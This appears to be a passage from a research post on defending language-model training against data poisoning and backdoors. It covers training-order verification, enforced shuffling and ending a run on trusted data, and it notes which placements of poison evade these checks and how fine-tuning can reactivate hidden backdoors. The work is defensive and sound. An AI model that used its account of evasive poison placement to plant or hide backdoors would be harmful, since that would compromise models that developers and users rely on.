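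This method doesn't check a declared order, because each server used its own random seed, so even honest servers trained in different orders. Jia and colleagues argue that a clean-data backdoor would still produce an unusual update, but they didn't test one. Giving every server the same seed would make the check stricter, since honest results would then differ only because of hardware and software. Jia and colleagues' preferred distance measure works only for classifiers, so the method isn't ready for models that generate text.

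### What shuffling does against ordinary poison

A poisoned model can pass all of these checks. If the poisoned documents were already in the dataset when the trainer committed to it, an honest trainer will train on them exactly as declared. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave this case out of scope.

An enforced shuffle still prevents an insider from building batches dense with poison, placing poison just before training ends, or choosing clean batches that imitate poisoned ones. Someone who posts documents on the web never controlled the order anyway. Shuffling may even help them, since evenly spread poison worked best in the Llama fine-tuning tests.

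Shuffling therefore defends well against tampering with the order but poorly against poisoned data. A developer who knows which sources are less trustworthy could do better by training on them first and shuffling only within each group. The poisoned documents would still be too spread out for their density to matter much. If 250 of them fell in the first tenth of a run as long as Pythia's, there would be only one in every 57 batches on average. A verifier could still check the order, because Choi and colleagues' scheme allows a separate seed for each dataset in a sequence.

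### Ending on trusted data

Backdoors weaken once poisoned examples stop appearing, which is the argument for ending a run on trusted data. Harmless examples nearly eliminated an early backdoor in the Llama fine-tuning runs, but trusted web text at the end of pretraining would be more like the clean text in the Pythia tests, where backdoors faded slowly.

Reserving the final tenth of a Pythia-length run for trusted text would give 14,300 clean steps, nearly five times the longest stretch tested. However, the learning rate is low by then, and those steps contribute only about 2% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. If forgetting depends on that sum, the trusted text would remove much less of the backdoor than its length suggests. Keeping the learning rate higher might remove more, but it could also make the finished model worse.

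Trusted data can also be poisoned. A filter for high-quality text isn't designed to detect triggers, and even a Wikipedia snapshot can contain malicious edits. Any poison in the final stage would have little clean training after it, so a small, carefully checked trusted set is probably safer than a large one that only looks reputable.

A low attack success rate after the final stage wouldn't prove the defence worked, because later fine-tuning can reactivate a hidden backdoor. A developer could test the defence by planting the same harmless backdoor in two models trained on identical documents, one with the trusted text last and the other with it shuffled throughout. Testing both again after post-training would show whether putting the trusted text last removed the backdoor or only hid it.
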